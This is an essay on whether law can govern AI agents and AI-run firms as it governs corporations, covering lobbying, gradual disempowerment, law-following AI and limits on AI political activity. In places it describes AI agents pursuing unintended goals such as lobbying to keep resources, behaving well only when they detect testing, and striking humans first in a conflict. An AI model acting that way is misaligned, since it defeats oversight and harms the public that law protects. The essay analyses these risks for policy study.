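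The idea that AI systems will lobby for their own aims is even more speculative. The usual argument is that an agent with almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps its money, computing power and permission to operate, so it would have a reason to oppose laws that restrict AI. The agent would need a lasting goal that its developers didn't intend, and it would have to find politics an easier way to protect itself than the alternatives. The alleged cyberattacks behind California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show that agents can do things their developer didn't want, but they weren't attempts to change the law.

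Denmark's Synthetic Party, which a group of artists founded in 2022, is the nearest thing to an AI system with a political programme. Its policies came from an AI model, but Schneier calls it more of an art project than a popular movement.

Researchers could study the question directly by giving an agent a simulated company, a budget and a regulation that costs the company money, telling it nothing about politics, and recording whether it tries to change the regulation. They could repeat the test with a regulation that restricts the agent but costs the company nothing. Lobbying against the first regulation would show only that the agent understood its job, while lobbying against the second would be evidence of an aim its user hadn't given it.

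## What corporate influence implies for governing AI agents as corporations are governed

AI agents could help weaken the law that governs them without having political aims of their own, because the firms that use them may want that law changed. This complicates a common argument that law will cope with AI agents because it has coped with corporations.

### The precedent and the objection to it

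The argument from corporate precedent runs as follows:

1. A corporation is not a human being, and it pursues goals that may differ from those of anyone in it.
2. Ordinary law, through lawsuits, regulation and fines, has governed corporations tolerably well.
3. AI agents resemble corporations in the respects that made this possible.
4. Therefore ordinary law can govern AI agents.

Few people argue outright for governing AI agents as corporations are governed, but several rely on parts of the argument. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, suggested corporate personhood as a possible model for AI. Before limited liability, owners were responsible for all of a company's debts, so companies stayed small and closely watched. Scherer noted that manufacturers are similarly liable for defective products however careful they were, which gives them a reason to limit what AI systems can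 learn after sale. Giving AI a separate legal existence might one day solve this problem, as it did for companies.

The objection draws on the same history:

1. Corporations have changed the law that governs them by lobbying, reincorporating, spending on elections and suing.
2. When the law corrected corporations anyway, it did so through people, including employees who talked, voters who were angry and officials who prosecuted.
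3. AI agents, and firms run by them, depend less on such people.
4. Therefore the history of corporations gives less reason for confidence about AI agents than it seems to.

The objection leaves open whether law can govern AI agents. It attacks only one reason for thinking so.

### How alike are corporations and AI agents?

A corporation can pursue a goal for longer than any of its employees stays. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2021 paper by Leggett that calls corporations "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Leggett complained that American corporations had gained a right to political speech without the conscience that restrains most human speakers.

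Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, thinks the comparison between corporations and AI fails. Corporations are groups of people, and an investigator can eventually trace a corporation's decisions to some of them, whereas even the developers of an AI system may not know why it acted. He also warns that if AI systems became legal persons, a manufacturer could tell an injured customer to sue a machine that owns nothing.

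His objection is weaker when an AI agent works for a human client, because she set the goal and a court can hold her responsible for it. It is strongest when the entity has no owner. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a case in between, in which a founder gives a team of AI agents their first instructions and then leaves them to run the company. If the agents infringe a patent, the company may have to pay, but a court could struggle to hold the founder responsible for something he neither ordered nor knew about.

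Courts can control corporations partly because corporations have assets to seize, officers to imprison and a limited number of employees. An AI-run firm has assets, but it may have no officers who make decisions, and it can deploy ten thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when humans do them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI. A person who writes to an agency about a proposed rule is taking part in government, but an AI agent that sends ten thousand different letters may prevent officials from considering anyone else's comments.

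AI agents are easier to govern than corporations in one respect, because a developer can copy an agent and see how it behaves in a thousand invented situations before releasing it, which a regulator can't do with a board of directors. These tests would miss an agent that behaved well only when it recognised that it was being tested.

### Meat and tobacco

Law has governed corporations well in some industries and badly in others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, such as steamboats, mining, aviation and meatpacking. The companies could do this because workers and customers bore most of the cost. Once regulation made the companies bear it, they stopped competing this way.

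In 1904 Upton Sinclair spent seven weeks among the workers of Chicago's stockyards. His novel *The Jungle* came out in February 1906, and disgusted readers bought less meat. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators, who confirmed much of what Sinclair had described, and signed a federal meat inspection law in June. The packers fought the bill, and their allies in the House removed a rule that would have required dates on cans and made taxpayers pay for the inspections instead of the packers. But the inspections went ahead. At worst this was weak capture, in Carpenter and Moss's terms, because the public was better off with the law than without it. The law did almost nothing for the workers, whom Sinclair had mainly wanted to help.

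Kulveit and colleagues cite tobacco as an industry that used its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. After the Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission planned to require a blunt warning on packs and in advertisements. In 1965 Congress instead required a milder warning on packs and barred the commission from requiring one in advertisements until 1969. The Food and Drug Administration gained authority over cigarettes only in 2009.

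Some of the most damaging evidence against the tobacco companies came from insiders. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents, which reached the press in 1994. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, testified against it the next year. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years.

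Whether this record is tolerable depends on how much harm people suffer while they wait. The Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking and second-hand smoke had killed more than 20 million Americans since the first report. Congress regulated meat four months after Sinclair's book appeared, but took 45 years after the first smoking report to give a health agency power over cigarettes. One reason is that bad meat makes people ill within days, while lung cancer takes decades to appear and sometimes has other causes. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast between transport and social media. After a crash, people usually know which company to blame, but researchers still disagree about the harm recommendation algorithms do.

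Political influence resembles tobacco and social media more than meat. Voters can't see effects as small as those Kang estimated for lobbying. The successes of safety regulation are therefore good evidence that law can stop a company from selling dangerous products, but much weaker evidence that it can stop a company from gradually changing the law.

### What a corporation needs people for

| Task | Ordinary corporation | AI-run firm |
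|---|---|---|
| Carry out a harmful decision | Needs employees who go along with it | Needs software that doesn't refuse |
| Keep the decision secret | Needs everyone who knows to stay quiet | Needs to protect its records |
| Write to thousands of officials | Needs staff or a lobbying firm | Can do it with software |
| Keep working through a strike | Needs replacement workers | Can continue office work, but not most physical work |
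| Sue in federal court | Needs a licensed lawyer | Needs a licensed lawyer |
| Change a law | Needs legislators or voters | Needs legislators or voters |

A secret is much more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose 100 employees know that a product is dangerous, and each has a 1 percent chance of telling a journalist in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If only three people know, the chance is about 3 percent.

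An AI-run firm may leave better evidence, though. If the law made it keep complete logs, investigators could read every step its agents took. Brown & Williamson's critics had to rely on whatever Williams managed to copy. Investigators could also run a copy of the agent with the same instructions and see what it did.

Companies act as a check on each other, as employees and voters do. In the 2026 elections, for example, AI companies and their investors paid for opposing campaigns. AI-run firms might restrain each other in the same way. But rivals often share an interest in the rules that apply to all of them, and AI-run firms would presumably agree that the law shouldn't limit what they can own or spend.

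The premise that AI agents depend less on people is still mostly a forecast. People chose the goals in every documented campaign that used AI, and no AI-run firm is known to have lobbied for itself. The table shows what would change if firms replaced their staff with AI, and that an AI-run firm would still have to persuade human legislators.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader version of the objection. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Strikers can stop a factory, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them.

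If AI systems do most of the work, this second source of human influence weakens. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose business to firms that don't. The winners then use their money to obtain policies that favor further automation, which makes them richer. This can happen without anyone planning it or the AI systems wanting power. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

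Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Both cases suggest that people can keep political influence after their labor stops mattering, if elections still work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections work because human officials run them and human police would refuse to help cancel them, and that those jobs might be automated too.

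*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. The history of corporate influence supports them only partly. Wealth does buy policy, especially on subjects few voters follow, but Kang estimates that extra spending achieves less and less, and companies give politicians surprisingly little money. Neither finding fits a process in which each political victory pays for a larger one. But this evidence comes from a time when companies depended on human workers, so it can't settle what would happen if they didn't.

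### Control through regulation of the companies

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI systems will take over in this way. They regard AI as a tool that people can control, as they have controlled other powerful technologies. They see options between having a human approve every action and trusting the system completely. Auditors can check an agent before and after its release, engineers can limit which accounts and tools it can use, and automatic cut-offs can stop it when something goes wrong. They also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would give regulators time to act.

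They worry more about people using AI to advance their own interests, and list inequality and concentration of power among the more important risks. On this view, a company that uses agents to flood legislators with letters is a familiar problem, and the remedy is to regulate the company.

The prediction that market forces will encourage control of AI rests on the claim that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This is plausible for accidents, such as a delivery robot hitting pedestrians, but less so for political influence. An agent that lobbies well and does exactly what its owner wants is good business, and the better she controls it, the more effectively it can change the law for her.

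Kapoor and Narayanan's remedy also needs legislators willing to regulate. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they concede that American policymaking works badly, which they blame on decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. They note that Congress hasn't acted even on transparency and auditing, where they and their opponents agree. They still prefer better ordinary policymaking to emergency powers, and they may be right, but ordinary policymaking is the process lobbyists know best.

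Another critique, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, argues that AI's effects could be gradual even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. A slow start would give regulators time, but they could still face a different kind of problem later.

### Trade instead of conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a more pessimistic assumption, that AI systems as capable as humans will pursue goals that humans don't share. They argue that under present law, the two sides would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disabling the other first, even though both would be better off at peace.

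One proposal would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. An AI system that could keep what it earned would have something to lose from a conflict with people.

An example with invented numbers shows how trade could keep the peace. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 50 to whichever side makes it, and peace without trade is worth nothing. Each side then has a reason to attack. Now suppose trade brings each side 3 a year, and each values next year's gains at 95 percent of this year's. Peace is then worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 60, more than an attack. If they value next year's gains at only 90 percent, peace is worth 30 and the reason to attack returns. Trade also prevents attacks only if each side expects the other to keep the peace, because a side that expects an attack will still want to strike first.

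Corporations are a good precedent for the argument that property and contract rights would make an attack less attractive to an AI system. Companies with these rights rarely take up arms, but they do lobby. A firm with money and enforceable contracts can hire a lobbyist, and it has more reason to do so once it owns property that a new law might affect. The same rights would therefore also give an AI system the means to influence legislation.

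Salib and Goldstein could correctly answer that lobbying is much better than violence. They also say that catastrophic conflict could occur even if AI systems had these rights, and that basic rights are a precondition for imposing legal duties on them. But if AI systems could lobby against those duties, or pay humans to do so, legislators might have to settle the limits on AI political activity before granting the rights.

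### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, address the loss of human refusal most directly. They want developers to design AI agents that obey the law even when the person giving the orders tells them not to, rather than "AI henchmen" that would do anything for their principals. The law could place duties on AI agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that governments should check that agents will obey the law before giving them official power.

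Law-following agents would take over one of the most important things employees do, which is refusing illegal orders. If a manager told a law-following agent to forge letters from constituents, it would refuse, and so would every copy of it. A human workforce is less reliable, because a manager who asks enough people can usually find someone willing.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises a technical objection to the proposal, which is that developers train modern AI systems instead of programming them rule by rule, so they can't simply write legality into the code. They would have to rely on training and testing, which can make unlawful behavior rare but can't rule it out.

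The larger difficulty with corporate influence is that most of it is legal. Citigroup broke no law when it drafted a bill on swaps, and neither did the companies that paid for the Proposition 22 campaign. A law-following AI agent could do the same work, and would then be obeying laws it had helped to change.

Human insiders also sometimes do good by breaking rules. Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, and Brown & Williamson sued him for violating it. Williams took documents he had no right to take. An agent that always honoured its legal obligations might have kept secret what both men revealed. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving agents a clear duty to report certain dangers to a public authority, but companies would have reason to keep the list short.

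### Proposals to limit political activity

Several proposals would let AI-run firms do business while limiting their political activity. Legislators could repeal any of these limits, so it matters whether the people who lose from one could organise against it. It also matters whether a limit would silence human owners, who have rights of their own.

**Economic capacity without political capacity.** The law could let an AI-run firm own property, make contracts and sue over them, but not lobby, spend on elections or challenge regulations on constitutional grounds. These are roughly the rights that Salib and Goldstein want for AI systems. The firm couldn't campaign to repeal these limits, but its owners could, and so could the developers that sell it software, which already have many lobbyists. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects that legal personhood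 for AI would further entrench developers' power.

The rule would restrict the owners' use of the firm but leave them free to speak and spend as individuals. This is its main loophole, because the firm could pay its profits to an owner who then gives them to a super PAC. A firm could also escape the rule by appointing a human director to approve whatever the software proposed. Under *Citizens United*, the owners would have a strong case against the ban on election spending. The limit on lobbying would face a challenge too, since the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. If courts agreed with Salib that AI output isn't protected speech, a state could limit what software sends on its own, but probably not a letter that an owner has read and adopted. Ehrett suggests that companies will find it easiest to claim AI output as their own corporate speech.

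Reyes suggests that autonomous entities, which humans may neither control nor own, might need only enough legal personality to buy insurance and to be sued by people they injure. The entities would have no other rights. Reyes contrasts them with ordinary corporations, which have a wider but still restricted set of rights, and with businesses that many people run together through software, which might deserve more.

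This restriction would silence almost nobody if it applied only to ownerless entities, since a founder could still speak for himself. The entity couldn't hire lobbyists or challenge its status in court. But to buy insurance it would need money and at least one enforceable contract, and legislators might find reasons to add other rights. Scherer notes that corporations started with contract and property rights and accumulated others over time. States could also compete to offer more rights. Wyoming approved a law on companies managed by algorithms in 2021, and Tennessee passed a similar one in 2022. Chesterman expects that if one state gave AI systems legal personality, others would probably recognise it. He thinks any state could grant it now but none should.

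A law could require a named person to sign every letter to an official, campaign payment and lawsuit, and make that person liable if it was fraudulent. Owners could still speak through the firm by signing. But the rule would burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and in 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A rule limited to messages that software writes and sends for a company would be easier to defend.

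If a person must approve each message, firms would probably weaken the rule by complying carelessly, and they might never need to get it repealed. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a human who must approve every decision often becomes a rubber stamp. Someone who signs 10,000 letters in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each. The rule would work better with a limit on how many messages one person may approve in a day, but trade associations and charities that organise letter campaigns would then oppose it alongside the AI-run firms.

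Congress could close the Lobbying Disclosure Act's gap on AI lobbying by requiring any client that spends more than a set amount on lobbying to register, whether people or software do the work. The filing could list the lobbying contacts an AI agent made and who instructed it. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track AI's role in lobbying as an early warning.

Disclosure restricts owners least, because it stops nobody from speaking. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying disclosure law in 1954, after reading it narrowly. A disclosure law could be repealed, but journalists and rival lobbyists use such reports and would notice if they disappeared. A weaker definition of AI lobbying is a more likely threat. If every firm uses AI to draft its letters, a report that says only "AI assisted" is worthless, so the law would have to distinguish an agent that contacts officials from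 a program that corrects spelling. Disclosure also doesn't limit influence by itself. Texas and Louisiana passed truck weight limits that openly favored the railroads.

A state could use its corporate law to withhold the power to spend on elections from AI-run firms alone, following the method of Hawaii's Act 11 and Montana's I-194. A limit that covered only ownerless entities would be easier to defend in court because it would silence no owners. A limit on firms with human owners would face the same constitutional objections as Act 11 and I-194, and a judge might also ask why the state had singled out firms for using software.

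States could repeal the limit quickly, because those that wanted incorporation fees would have a reason to, as Delaware had a reason to pass SB 21. Act 11 and I-194 reduce that pressure by also covering companies formed elsewhere, but that coverage is the part most open to challenge in court. A state constitutional amendment would be harder to repeal, but mistakes in it would also be harder to fix. Proposition 22, the companies' own law, has similar protection because it is very hard to amend.

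A limit on ownerless entities would be fairly modest by Kapoor and Narayanan's standards. It would restrict the entities themselves rather than companies that make tools, and an ordinary legislature could pass it. It would still be precautionary, since nobody has documented the harm it is meant to prevent. But it would probably be easier to pass now, when hardly anyone has money invested in ownerless entities, than after they own property and employ people who would lose their jobs if they closed.
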